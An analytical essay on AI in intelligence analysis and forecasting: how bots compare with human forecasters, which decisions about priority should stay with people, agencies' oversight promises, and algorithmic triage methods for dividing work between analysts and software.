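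The website Metaculus ran a more recent comparison between January and May 2026. Ten of its professional forecasters, known as Pros, answered 99 of the questions that the bots answered. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, or whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by a certain date. The bots could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus then combined each side's answers into a team forecast.

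The scores below compare, on a logarithmic scale, the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to the true outcome. A negative score means the Pros did better. On a yes-or-no question, for example, a score of −20 would result if the bots gave the true outcome 49% and the Pros gave it 60%.

| Questions | Bots' score, second quarter of 2025 | Bots' score, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | −14.8 | −2.5 |
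| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.0 |
| Numeric | −23.2 | +3.5 |
| All | −20.0 | −1.3 |

The spring difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −4.9 to +2.4). The differences between question types may not last, because they are based on few questions, only nine of them multiple-choice. The spring result doesn't fit Good Judgment's statement in July that the Pros had led every one of these competitions "by a large margin".

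Nine of the ten Pros still had a higher total score than any single bot. Combining forecasts helped the bots. The best bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pros' team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. But adding dozens of weaker bots made the combined forecast worse.

An AI system has since won the Metaculus Cup, an open competition in which people and bots forecast about 50 questions each season. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and Preseen's AI came third. Metaculus forecasters then gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer cup. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that a bot won it on 5 September and that other AI systems came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

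One cup is a small test, luck strongly affects the results, and the entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Its questions covered about four months of events, such as the price of oil or the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Together with the other results, though, it gives little reason to assume that a skilled person will beat the best AI systems on short-term questions with clear answers.

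These were all live tests, in which nobody knew the answers when the forecasts were submitted. Developers often test systems on past events instead, which is riskier because a search can return articles written after the event. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites this as one reason to distrust earlier claims that bots had matched superforecasters.

Less is known about other kinds of question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems tested by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Nobody has had time to test AI forecasts over decades. Both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI, possibly because the usual method of starting from historical rates works badly there.

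### Combining people and AI

In a 2024 trial, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave 991 people either a capable LLM assistant or a weaker one and asked them six forecasting questions. The capable assistant improved accuracy by roughly a quarter, even when the researchers had prompted it to give overconfident advice. The trial tested whether AI could help people who were mostly not expert forecasters. Now that the best systems rival superforecasters, it would be more useful to know whether people can still improve an AI forecast.

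Comparable trials with current systems seem to be lacking, so most of the recent evidence comes from practitioners. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he treats his firm's system like another professional forecaster who helps him improve his predictions. Good Judgment uses AI for tasks from writing questions to drafting reports but keeps people involved in all its client work. It has not found LLMs to equal superforecasters in that work, though it describes its sample as small. Both firms sell forecasts, and neither account compares AI alone with AI and a person working together.

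The earlier review of 106 experiments gives some reason for doubt, because people tended to make results worse where the AI was already better. Simply averaging the human and AI forecasts may work better than letting a person revise the AI's answer. Metaculus could easily check this by averaging the Pros' and the bots' forecasts on the 99 questions and comparing the average's score with each team's.

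Averaging a forecaster's estimate with an AI's helps most when the two make different mistakes. Suppose events of a certain kind happen 20% of the time. If the forecaster's estimate is 30% and the AI's is 10%, the average is 20%, which is correct. If both estimates are based on the same ten alarming reports and come out at 40% and 50%, the average is 45%. That is off by 25 points, no better than the two estimates' errors on average. A forecaster who takes her evidence from the AI's search therefore loses much of the benefit of a second opinion.

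According to Good Judgment, the Financial Times compared superforecasters with an AI on American interest-rate decisions. The AI did about as well as the market, and its explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 decision, the superforecasters were certain of a cut, while market prices implied a probability in the low 90s and the AI's forecast had dipped below 90%. The superforecasters were right, though a single decision can't show whether their certainty was justified. Their forecast did differ from the market's, which was the AI's main source, and people would need to do this regularly to be worth adding to an AI forecast.

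### Strategic warning and unforeseen crises

Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025), in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, asked whether AI could give governments earlier notice of events such as coups and invasions. The study was a joint project of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, and the Alan Turing Institute's security centre. The researchers reviewed three years of literature, examined commercial tools, and interviewed academics, people from industry, and officials who produce or use conflict models. They did not run a forecasting test, so their findings largely reflect what their sources knew and believed.

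Researchers found that no AI system could reliably and consistently predict geopolitical flashpoints. The tools they examined did narrower jobs. Some gave countries a risk score for instability up to two years ahead, some forecast the outcome of expected events such as elections, and some predicted where events would happen within days or weeks. Governments often learned little from the risk scores, because they already knew, for example, that Niger is less stable than Denmark.

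Balakrishnan and colleagues gave two main reasons. The first is that conflicts are rare and the records of them are patchy. Most repositories hold a few dozen to a few hundred examples, when a general model might need tens of thousands. The second is that individual decisions are very hard to predict. Their example is the fruit seller who set himself on fire and triggered the Arab Spring. No agency would have been watching him. They compare the problem to a forest fire, where observers can measure the dry wood and predict the fire's path but not when someone will strike a match.

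They therefore saw the most promise in tracking the conditions for conflict and in working out possible outcomes straight after a shock, especially in regions that intelligence services usually neglect.

Results since April 2025 weaken the general finding. The study focused on models that predict from conflict data, while the systems that now rival superforecasters are general LLMs that read the news. They don't need thousands of past coups to learn from, and Metaculus has asked them questions such as whether the United States would attack Iran. Using AI just after a shock also looks more practical than it did. Once protests have begun, "Will they spread to a neighbouring country by March?" is an ordinary short-term question, the kind AI systems answer well. Preparing for shocks that haven't happened requires conditional forecasts, for which the evidence is weaker.

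The finding about triggers still holds, because a forecaster can be very accurate without giving any warning. Suppose a country has a coup once every 50 months on average. A system that forecasts 2% every month gets a Brier score of about 0.02, which looks excellent, yet its forecast was no higher in the month of the coup than in the other 49. A forecaster who foresaw the coup perfectly would score only 0.02 better, a difference that could easily go unnoticed in an average over many questions.

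### Who thinks of the question

ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments give forecasters the questions, so they measure how well people and AI systems answer, but not whether anyone would have thought to ask. Intelligence failures often happen at that earlier stage. A forecaster asked in November 2019 about the chance of a pandemic within six months could have given a sensible number, but few people had a reason to ask.

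Machines already generate forecasting questions in large numbers. Half of the 500 questions in each round of ForecastBench come from automatic templates. A template can produce questions about whether any of a thousand data series will rise by a certain date, but it can't identify the need for a new series. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones to guide its search, which may uncover something unexpected but always aims to answer the original question.

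In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Mantic co-founder Toby Shevlane claims that the most advanced models can formulate their own questions about the future and assign probabilities to the possible outcomes. His industry sells this capability, and the article cites no test of whether the questions are any good.

A question can be clear, easy to settle and accurately answered but still be unimportant. Good Judgment points out that ForecastBench's market questions include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. Good Judgment takes its own topics from decision-makers, which ties them to real needs but limits them to dangers that decision-makers have already thought of.

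Researchers could directly test the ability to ask good questions. They would give several AI systems and several groups of analysts the same month of news and have each write 20 questions about the next six months. After six months, judges would rate how useful each question would have been, without knowing who wrote it. They would also list the major events of the period and check which ones each set of questions covered. Knowing the outcomes could bias the judges' ratings, so they should also rate some of the questions at the start.

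Cheap forecasts offer another way to catch events that nobody foresaw. An agency could keep broad questions open, such as whether each country's leader will lose power within a year. Such a question could have covered Tunisia in 2010 even if nobody knew about the fruit seller. Covering ten kinds of event in 190 countries would take 1,900 questions. At the $8 that FutureSearch charged for its forecast about colds, one round would cost about $15,000. Hindustan Times reports that human superforecasts can cost more than $10,000 each, and at $10,000 a round would cost $19 million.

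Somebody would then have to decide which of the 1,900 answers deserve attention. The largest rises in probability since last week can be a misleading guide, because forecasts vary from one run to the next. If each forecast typically varies by two percentage points, the largest of 1,900 rises will be about seven points even when nothing has changed. An analyst who sees only the seven-point rise and the name of the country has the same problem as the forecaster with ten alarming reports. She needs to know how large the largest rise usually is in an ordinary week.

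## Which decisions about priority should stay with people

Agencies usually promise that people will keep making decisions about priority, such as which forecasts to act on first. The promise is vague because prioritisation consists of several decisions, which differ in how often they come up, how much they depend on values, and how soon anyone notices a mistake.

### Six decisions

In the oyster case, setting a requirement means the Australian government decides it wants to know how the virus might arrive, which leaves its analysts less time for other questions. Weighing harms means deciding how bad an outbreak would be compared with a week's delay at the ports or a missed case of cattle disease. Choosing the cut-off determines how many reports go unread. An analyst closes a line of inquiry when she stops looking into equipment sales after finding nothing for three months. She raises a warning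 when she interrupts an official with news that may need action today. Someone or something also has to put the morning's 200 routine reports in order.

Handing one of these decisions to a machine can hand over another by accident. Suppose reading a report takes 89 seconds of an analyst's time, at a cost of about $2, and software estimates the probability that each report is important. If the estimates are sound, a report is worth reading when

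probability that it is important × cost of missing an important report > cost of reading it

A team that discards every report scored below 1% is acting as if a missed report cost it $200. If a miss would really cost $20,000, the cut-off should be 0.01%. An engineer who picks 1% because it is a round number has put a value on a missed report without realising it. The team may not have enough staff to read every report above the lower cut-off, but then its manager should know what the shortage costs.

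### Accuracy

The most familiar argument for human control is that people judge importance better than machines do, and that whoever judges better should decide.

The claim that people judge better than AI has become much harder to defend. Leading AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters, and GPT-5.4 screened papers about as well as a trained person. Those results concern probability and relevance, which are different from importance, but there is little evidence that people judge importance well either. Hagar's raters barely agreed on which uses of AI were newsworthy, so there was hardly a human standard to judge the software against.

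Volume also matters when deciding whether people's better judgement justifies giving them control. Imagine an analyst who recognises 90% of the important reports she reads but has time for only one report in 50. If she picks reports at random, she finds 1.8% of the important ones on average. Software that reads everything but recognises only half of the important reports still finds far more, as long as it doesn't flag more than she has time to check. The agency therefore finds more if software reads first, even if she is the better judge of each report. An agency that keeps people in control because they judge better also has to keep testing whether they still do, because a rule based on the weaknesses of last year's models may already be out of date.

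### Context

A stronger version of the argument is that people should be better at judging priority because they can take context into account. Woods, Patterson and Roth (1998) argued in *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?*, a report for the US Air Force, that "there are no facts of fixed significance". What a piece of data means depends on what else is happening, what else could be happening, what happened before, and what the reader expects or intends. Software that scores each document alone leaves out all of this.

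They illustrate the point with the civil war in Zaire in 1997. Many reports gave the same basic fact, that a town had fallen to the rebels, but the towns mattered for different reasons. Lubutu mattered because the rebels were pursuing refugees from a rival ethnic group, and Lubumbashi mattered for control of minerals. The capture of Kasindi showed that the rebels' Ugandan allies had crossed the border, and the capture of Kisangani showed that the rebels could fight government forces effectively. A filter for captured towns could easily have given all four reports the same score.

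A report's significance can also change after it arrives. Kabila's old ties to the leaders of Uganda and Rwanda would have seemed a minor detail until he unexpectedly emerged as the leader of the rebellion. Those ties then helped to explain his rise and the later course of the war.

How much a report matters also depends on what its reader already believes. A plant operator who thinks everything is normal treats an alarm as the first sign of trouble. If she is already carrying out a repair, the same alarm may mean that her diagnosis was wrong. Similarly, an analyst who has settled on an explanation for an outbreak needs to see the report that contradicts it, even if that report would have told her little a week earlier.

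Woods and colleagues called people the only known model of how to pick out what matters as the context changes. That was fair in 1998, but an LLM can now take in much of that context. It could probably explain why the capture of a town on the Ugandan border deserved attention if it had a map, a history of the war and the requirement. The reader's expectations and intentions are harder to give it. An official may be considering a secret negotiation that she won't write down, and an analyst may not realise which of her assumptions are worth writing down. One sentence about students' habits might have stopped the university's AI Companion from querying harmless network tunnels, but the analysts didn't know to write it until they had seen the mistake.

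There seems to be little evidence on how much context improves an LLM's ranking of real intelligence reports. An agency could test this cheaply by having an LLM rank the same reports with and without the analyst's working notes. It could then check which ranking is closer to one that experienced analysts made independently.

Changing context is a problem for human readers too. Someone who set aside a report on Kabila's friends in 1990 is unlikely to return to it seven years later. A person would need nearly 2,500 hours to read 100,000 old reports at 89 seconds each. An LLM could rescore them all for $1,000, at a cent per report, whenever the situation changed, if the agency had kept them and someone noticed the change. The context argument is therefore a strong objection to software that judges each document once and in isolation, but a much weaker one to software in general.

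### Values and purposes

A document's importance depends on what the decision-maker values and is trying to do, so even a machine with perfect information about everything else would need her priorities as an input. In a democracy, elected leaders and the officials who answer to them are responsible for choosing the government's aims. Software has no authority to choose them, so people must set the priorities.

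But a machine can apply values once someone has stated them, and leaders do state them. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Director of National Intelligence to "prioritize the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies" that threaten American security or competitiveness. An LLM could score incoming reports against that instruction. So the argument supports human control over the aims, but not having a person apply them to every report.

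But stated values often don't settle which work should come first. The order doesn't specify how much other work analysts should drop, or how a report on a foreign chip factory compares with one on troop movements. Suppose one report suggests a 10% chance of an outbreak that would cost oyster farmers $50 million, and another suggests a 1% chance of a ferry attack that would kill 20 people. The expected losses are $5 million and 0.2 lives, so the ferry report should come first only if preventing a death is worth more than $25 million.

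Software can calculate the $25 million figure. It can also identify the reports whose rank stays the same whatever value people put on a life, so nobody needs to rule on those. When the order of two reports depends on that value, someone with the authority to choose between them has to decide which comes first. Software could infer the value from past choices, but it would then repeat past neglect too.

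### Answerability

When an agency misses a warning, the public expects somebody to explain what happened and perhaps to resign. An LLM can produce an explanation but cannot resign, so only people can be answerable in this sense. Holding people answerable for a decision they did not control is unfair and does little good. It seems to follow that people must control any decision with serious consequences.

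A person can be formally in charge of a selection without controlling it. Dstl's pipeline handles over 300,000 articles a month, or about 10,000 a day. At 89 seconds each, checking one day's articles would take 247 hours. An official who approved the selection every evening would know almost nothing about what it left out. The public could blame her for mistakes, but her approval would not change what anyone read.

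A more modest version of the argument still holds. The official can decide which system the agency uses, what evidence of recall to require before using it, where to set the cut-off, and how many people check the discards. She has time to make these decisions and can explain them afterwards. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) take a similar view in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, a study commissioned by GCHQ (Britain's signals intelligence agency) and the Joint Intelligence Organisation. They hold whoever produces an assessment responsible for evaluating the accuracy and error rates of the AI methods behind it.

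### New kinds of event

Machines learn from past examples, and a new kind of event has none. People can imagine things that have never happened, so perhaps they should be the ones to watch for surprises. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which machine-learning models performed worse over time in 91% of cases, as new data became less like their training data.

However, people have no past examples of a new kind of event either. Most conservation organisations, for example, had not heard of microplastic pollution in 2010. The 91% figure also comes from a 2022 study and may not apply to current LLMs, which can assess an event from a description without having seen others like it.

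An analyst has an advantage over software that only reads what arrives, because she can phone the buyer in Tasmania and ask what he plans to do with the trays, which may not be in any document. But this helps only after something has made her curious about the buyer. The advantage is a good reason to give analysts time to follow up odd items, but a weaker reason to have people do the ranking.

### Shared errors

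Teams that rank their reports with the same model will overlook the same things, while people who read separately may catch what others missed. This is a reason to keep people involved even where the model is more accurate than any of them.

Shared training and culture can also lead experienced people to make the same errors without AI. Hughes and colleagues recount that the Butler Review of 2004 found that several key judgements of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee before the Iraq war did not properly reflect the limits of the underlying intelligence.

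If a model misses 20% of important reports and a second reader independently misses 20%, both will miss only 4%. But if a colleague misses 70% of the reports that the model missed, both will miss 14%. A different model that missed only 40% of those reports would reduce this to 8%, so it would be the better check. Trump's memorandum tells agencies to use AI from several suppliers so that they don't depend on one. This could also reduce shared errors, but only if the suppliers' models make different mistakes, which an agency would have to measure.

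### Disease surveillance and Canada's missing alert

Disease surveillance allows a comparison of automated and human-run services, because both watch for the same outbreaks. According to the PBS article on HealthMap, its automated alert about Wuhan came out about half an hour before one from ProMED, a volunteer-led service with human editors. But an epidemiologist at ProMED had started work on its alert hours earlier, after a contact emailed her about posts on Chinese social media, and that alert was more detailed. One night isn't enough to tell which kind of system works better. A fair comparison would measure how many outbreaks each caught over several years, how early it caught them, and how many false alarms it raised.

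At Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), software collects news reports from around the world and analysts decide which to pass on. *Reports of the Auditor General of Canada to the Parliament of Canada* (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, 2021) covered the network's alerts, among other subjects. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, Auditor General Karen Hogan explained that the network's daily reports contain links to news articles, while an alert should make its recipients stop, investigate and decide on a response. An alert therefore marks an item as a priority, whereas inclusion in the daily report shows only that it is relevant to public health.

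At the end of December 2019, the daily report linked to an article about the new virus. Radio Canada International's *Public health agency was unprepared for the pandemic says auditor general* (2021) says the report was emailed to domestic subscribers. Nobody issued an alert, though the agency's criteria required one for an unusual event with "the potential for serious impact or spread" (quoted in The Tyee, 2021). Hogan told a committee of the House of Commons of Canada (2021) that the network had gone against its own criteria.

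In July 2020, Grant Robertson reported in the *Globe and Mail* that since late 2018 the network's analysts had needed approval from senior managers to issue alerts. The evidence doesn't show that managers blocked an alert about the new pneumonia. The network still issued an alert in 2019, about an Ebola-like illness in Uganda, and CTV News reports that the analysts did not propose one for the pneumonia, even after suspected cases reached Canada. They may have stopped proposing alerts that they expected managers to refuse, or they may have thought that the daily report was enough. Hogan said it was unclear why no alert went out.

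Officials knew about the event even without an alert. The chief public health officer reacted to the daily report and alerted her provincial counterparts, as Hogan acknowledged in testimony on openparliament.ca. Hogan also called it speculative whether an alert would have changed the spread of the virus. Still, the software had found the article, and the event met the written criteria. People made every decision about the article's priority, but this did not ensure that they followed the criteria.

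A formal risk rating then made matters worse. Hogan told the committee that the agency used an untested risk assessment tool that was not designed to assess what would happen if the virus spread in Canada. The agency kept rating the risk as low while Canadian cases grew. CTV News calls the tool "an artificial intelligence tool", but Hogan described it only as a risk assessment tool, so this case is poor evidence about AI.

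Requiring several approvals makes a missed warning more likely, even if everyone is competent. If analysts propose 80% of the alerts they should, and two managers in turn each approve 90% of the alerts that reach them, only 65% of the alerts that should go out do. If either of two analysts could issue an alert alone, and each missed alerts independently of the other, 96% would go out.

That openness would produce more false alarms. If each analyst wrongly proposed alerts for 5% of harmless events and each manager stopped half of those they reviewed, 1,000 harmless events would lead to 12 or 13 false alerts. If two analysts could each issue alerts without approval, there would be about 98. Health officials might start to ignore alerts that were so often wrong, which is a reason to require approval. Which rule is better depends on how bad a missed outbreak is compared with a false alarm.

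### Who should make each decision

Decision-makers and the officials they appoint should continue to set requirements. Requirements are few, each commits analysts' time for months, and they express what the government is trying to do. Software can usefully propose questions that nobody has asked, but a person with authority should decide whether to adopt them.

The same people should decide how to weigh harms against each other. They should write down the weights before the reports arrive, so that software can apply the weights and flag the few cases where a different weight would change the order.

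A person should also set the cut-off, because the choice depends on how much it matters to miss something. She should use estimates of recall and reading time to choose it. Asking her to approve each exclusion would add nothing, since she couldn't read all the excluded items.

Closing a line of inquiry needs more caution than it may seem to, because it cuts off the evidence that would show the decision was wrong. Letting software close items is defensible where somebody regularly measures how often the closures are wrong, as a company can with reported emails. An agency can't easily measure this for a whole subject, such as the trade in used oyster equipment, so a named person should decide whether to close it and record the reason. Software should be free to reopen the subject when new evidence appears.

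People and machines should both be able to raise warnings, and neither should be able to suppress the other's warnings unseen. People should decide how to respond, because closing a port or evacuating an embassy has consequences that someone must justify. An agency may need to limit the number of machine warnings to protect officials' attention, but that limit is another cut-off, so someone should be responsible for it too.

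Machines can order the routine items because the volume is large and putting a report 40th instead of 10th does little harm if the analyst reads all 200 that day. If she reads only 50, the order determines which reports go unread, and whoever is responsible for that cut-off should know about it.

### What agencies say and what they have shown

According to *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), by the policy organisations SCSP and ASPI, American and Australian intelligence agencies were still cautious about deploying AI. They worried about the technical limits of generative AI and the lack of clear legal guidance.

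American agencies have since become more ambitious, while promising that people will stay in charge. On 9 April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, described AI "coworkers" that the agency plans to build into its analysts' software. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that he said AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts" but will help them draft key judgments. The tools will also help with triage and flag trends for people to review. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, reports that he said humans will continue to make the important decisions.

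Key judgments are the main conclusions of an intelligence report, so helping to draft them is close to helping with the thinking. Neither article lists the decisions that Ellis considers important. If triage is not among them, software could do the triage and so determine what evidence people have when they make the important decisions.

Ellis also disclosed that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes it as written with no human involvement. The three news accounts don't report its subject, its quality, or whether any decision-maker relied on it. They also don't say who chose the question, so a person could have set the requirement even if software wrote every word.

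The CIA's tools will also check drafts against tradecraft standards, Ellis said. The American standards, in Intelligence Community Directive 203, require analysts to describe the quality of their sources and explain their uncertainty, among other things. Such a check can catch a claim that has no source, but it can't reveal that a better source ranked too low for anyone to read, because the draft won't mention that source.

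The National Security Agency (NSA) has made a similar promise. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August 2026 that using AI "will always require that human to double-, triple-check" what the models produce, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. He was talking about checking that the agency complies with the law, not about looking for warnings that the software ranked too low. In September, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency's cybersecurity chief expects tasks that take days or weeks to go "much faster". Careful checking could use up much of the time saved, a risk that Hughes and colleagues also raise. The NSA also plans a new AI centre, which *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) reports should be fully operational in January 2027. None of this is evidence of how well AI triage works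 at the agency.

The June 2026 White House memorandum keeps commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable" for particular obligations. Agencies must not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and must respect constitutional rights and privacy law. The public text contains no rule on when a person must review what AI triage discards. Trump also ordered a governance policy and a classified annex, both due by early September, so more detailed rules may exist in secret.

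Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) says the memorandum's accountability language is strong but its enforcement is weak, because it creates no dedicated oversight mechanism or reporting requirement for those obligations. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, dismisses the references to civil liberties as "lip service".

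Trump's memorandum also cancelled the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security "and associated guidance". The cancelled guidance almost certainly includes the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which Biden's officials wrote to carry out the earlier memorandum. The framework banned agencies from distributing analysis based solely on AI output unless they clearly warned readers. It also classed producing finished intelligence solely with AI as a "high-impact" use, so agencies had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions and take steps against automation bias.

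Even those rules barely covered triage. The list of high-impact uses included AI that classifies someone as a suspected terrorist, but not AI that ranks reports. A broader definition covered AI whose output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to national security. An agency could have applied that definition to triage, but only if it regarded leaving a report unread as a decision.

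In Britain, Hughes and colleagues studied how analysts should tell senior officials about AI's part in an assessment. They held interviews or focus groups with 30 people and ran an election security exercise with 16 senior officials. Decision-makers were generally more confident in AI's ability to identify events than to determine their causes, and trusted its findings more when other sources agreed. Britain's analytic standards require comprehensive work, and the researchers noted that refusing to use AI could breach that requirement, but using it for triage could keep analysts searching "the same haystack repeatedly".

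They recommended standard wording for AI's limitations and guidance on when an assessment must mention AI. Officials would get training, further technical detail on request, and optional expert briefings just before high-stakes meetings. A formal programme would accredit the AI systems. These recommendations are not evidence that British agencies now work this way.

Triage would be a difficult case for the guidance. Software might pick 50 human-written reports from 9,000, and an analyst might then base an assessment entirely on those 50. A useful caveat for the official would cover how the software selected the reports and what share of relevant ones it tends to miss. Without this caveat, the assessment could look as if AI had played no part in it.

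Privacy campaigners worry that software will rank innocent people too high. In November 2026, Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* argued that British intelligence agencies can be exempt from safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law. It found serious gaps in the Investigatory Powers Act, the main law on surveillance by those agencies, and called for bans on some uses of AI, especially in automated decision-making. The researchers relied on limited public information and on assumptions drawn from other countries, so their account of what the agencies do is partly inference. The agencies' secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether staff make the decisions that officials say they make.

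## Dividing the work and checking it

Whoever sets the cut-off also has to decide how to use the team's limited reading time. Giving people the documents the software classifies with the lowest confidence can waste that time, because those documents may be just as hard for people to classify.

### Sending people the items where they help most

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, proposed a different approach, now called algorithmic triage. It estimates how likely the machine and a person each are to get an item wrong, and gives people the items where they would improve most on the machine:

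gain from a human reading = machine's expected loss − person's expected loss

The expected loss on an item is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the harm it would do. In *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021), Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez proved that, for a given machine and a limit on how many items people can read, the best policy is to give people the items where replacing the machine's reading with a person's would lower the expected loss by more than some threshold.

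Suppose a team must judge whether each of 200 articles deserves attention, 100 of type A and 100 of type B. It has time to read only 100, and all mistakes are equally serious. The machine misjudges 20% of type A articles and people misjudge 18%. For type B, the rates are 10% for the machine and 2% for people.

| Who judges what | Mistakes on type A | Mistakes on type B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
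| Machine judges everything | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| People read type A (confidence rule) | 18 | 10 | 28 |
| People read type B (loss rule) | 20 | 2 | 22 |

A confidence rule sends people type A because the machine is less reliable on it, and this lowers the error rate there by two points. The loss rule sends them type B, where the error rate falls by eight points. If a mistake on type A did more than four times as much harm as one on type B, the loss rule would send them type A instead. The team also needs separate error rates for relevance and importance, because a machine can be good at one and poor at the other on the same articles.

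Raghu and colleagues tested dividing work between doctors and an algorithm on photographs of the back of the eye, which are used to decide whether a diabetic patient needs a specialist. Doctors made mistakes on about 5.5% of the images and the algorithm on 4%. Dividing the images between them reduced this to about 3.5%, partly because the time saved let several doctors look at each remaining image. A simple confidence rule also did better than either alone, but by a smaller margin.

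One reason confidence rules gain less is that people and machines often find the same items hard. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people whether wildlife photographs contained an animal, using only photographs that an AI system had been unsure about. When people did not see the system's answer, they were right about 66% of the time on photographs it had classified correctly and 51% of the time on those it had got wrong, which is close to chance.

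### The error rates nobody knows

The loss rule requires both error rates. Raghu and colleagues could estimate them because several doctors had graded each photograph and doctors had settled the right answer by discussion. For a new item, neither the right answer nor the person's judgement is available, so Okati and colleagues trained a second model to approximate the best rule from past items. But if bankrupt oyster farms have never exported their trays, nobody can use past items to estimate how often the software or an analyst overlooks such reports.

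The error rates can be uncertain even for familiar items. If people made one mistake in 50 articles of type B, the best estimate would be 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 0.1% to nearly 11%. If it were 9%, reading type B would gain only one percentage point, and type A would be the better choice.

Researchers have built many "learning to defer" systems, which choose between their own answer and a person's. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, point out that these systems need a human judgement on every training item. Fraud analysts, their main example, usually see only the cases the model was unsure about, so their records are a poor guide to how they would do on the rest. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) reports a method that uses small assessment sets and needs up to 91.3% fewer expert labels. Measuring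 experts this way would take much less work, but someone still has to know the right answers.

Much of the testing also relies on simulated people. *FiFAR* (2023), a dataset for research on fraud alerts, contains the decisions of 50 synthetic analysts. Real people's accuracy can change within hours. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading breast scans, whose rate of correctly clearing healthy patients fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues designed a system that tracks each person's recent record and sends them fewer cases when their accuracy drops. In tests, again with simulated experts, it did better than systems that don't account for time. It also needs fairly prompt feedback on whether each judgement was right, which an intelligence team can seldom provide.

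A learned rule can be worse than a simple one. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compared two learned methods with five measures of uncertainty on images used to diagnose glaucoma. Several of the uncertainty measures were better at handing over the images the machine would have got wrong. One learned method mostly handed over images of diseased eyes, whether or not the machine would have classified them correctly. The study doesn't test the loss rule, because no doctors took part and neither learned method estimated doctors' errors. But it is a good reason to start with a simple rule and collect error rates before trusting a more complicated one.

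The length of the human queue matters too, because each item sent to people delays the others. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, send an LLM's answer to an expert only when

chance the answer is wrong × cost of a mistake > cost of adding it to the expert's queue

If an answer has a 20% chance of being wrong and a mistake costs $100, the expected loss is $20. An expert should check the answer when the queue is short and the extra reading costs $5, but not when a backlog raises that cost to $30. The model assumes that experts are always right, so with equal costs it would favour checking type A in the example above, even though people hardly help there.

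### Five ways to check

Because the error rates are uncertain, a team has to keep checking whether its division of work is sound. Five procedures can help, though the evidence for them is mostly indirect.

A team can reserve some reading time for articles picked at random from those the software rejected. Most will be uninteresting, but reading them provides feedback on documents that nobody would otherwise open. Saketos and colleagues describe the same problem in their setting. When their system accepts an LLM's answer, it gets no feedback on whether the answer was right, so a lucky early run can make it rely on the LLM too much permanently. Their algorithm uses a pessimistic estimate of the LLM's reliability until enough expert reviews show otherwise. It worked well in theory and in simulations with question-answering data, but it chooses what to review by the LLM's confidence rather than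 at random, and nobody has tried it with a working team.

A team can plant articles it already knows to be important to see whether the software or the readers miss them. Adding them before the software ranks the articles tests the software, and takes no reading time if someone removes them afterwards. Planting them among the discards tests the people who check the discards. Bono could see how often a false all-clear misled analysts in the phishing trial only because it included planted mistakes. Someone has to prepare the planted articles and make sure that none ends up in a real assessment. People can also pass such tests and still work poorly. In a set of labelled photographs, Mou and colleagues found nine people who had passed the official attention checks even though their accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions.

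If the analyst records a first judgement before seeing the machine's score, the score can't influence that judgement. This takes a little time, and more if she has to reread the article afterwards. Hiding the score may not be enough if she knows a machine is involved. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians cases of patients with severe breathing problems. An AI system estimated the likelihood of three possible causes, but for some clinicians it withheld an estimate and showed a message that it was deferring to them. These clinicians failed to give 42% of the treatments needed for the withheld conditions, compared with 31% when clinicians worked without AI.

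Bondi and colleagues found the opposite. People were right about 62% of the time when they knew only that the system had deferred, compared with 58% when they knew nothing about its decision. The clinicians could still see the AI's estimates for other conditions, and they may have taken a missing estimate as a sign that the condition was absent. An analyst who sees scores for most articles could misread a blank in the same way. It seems safer to hide every score until she has recorded her judgement, though neither study tested this.

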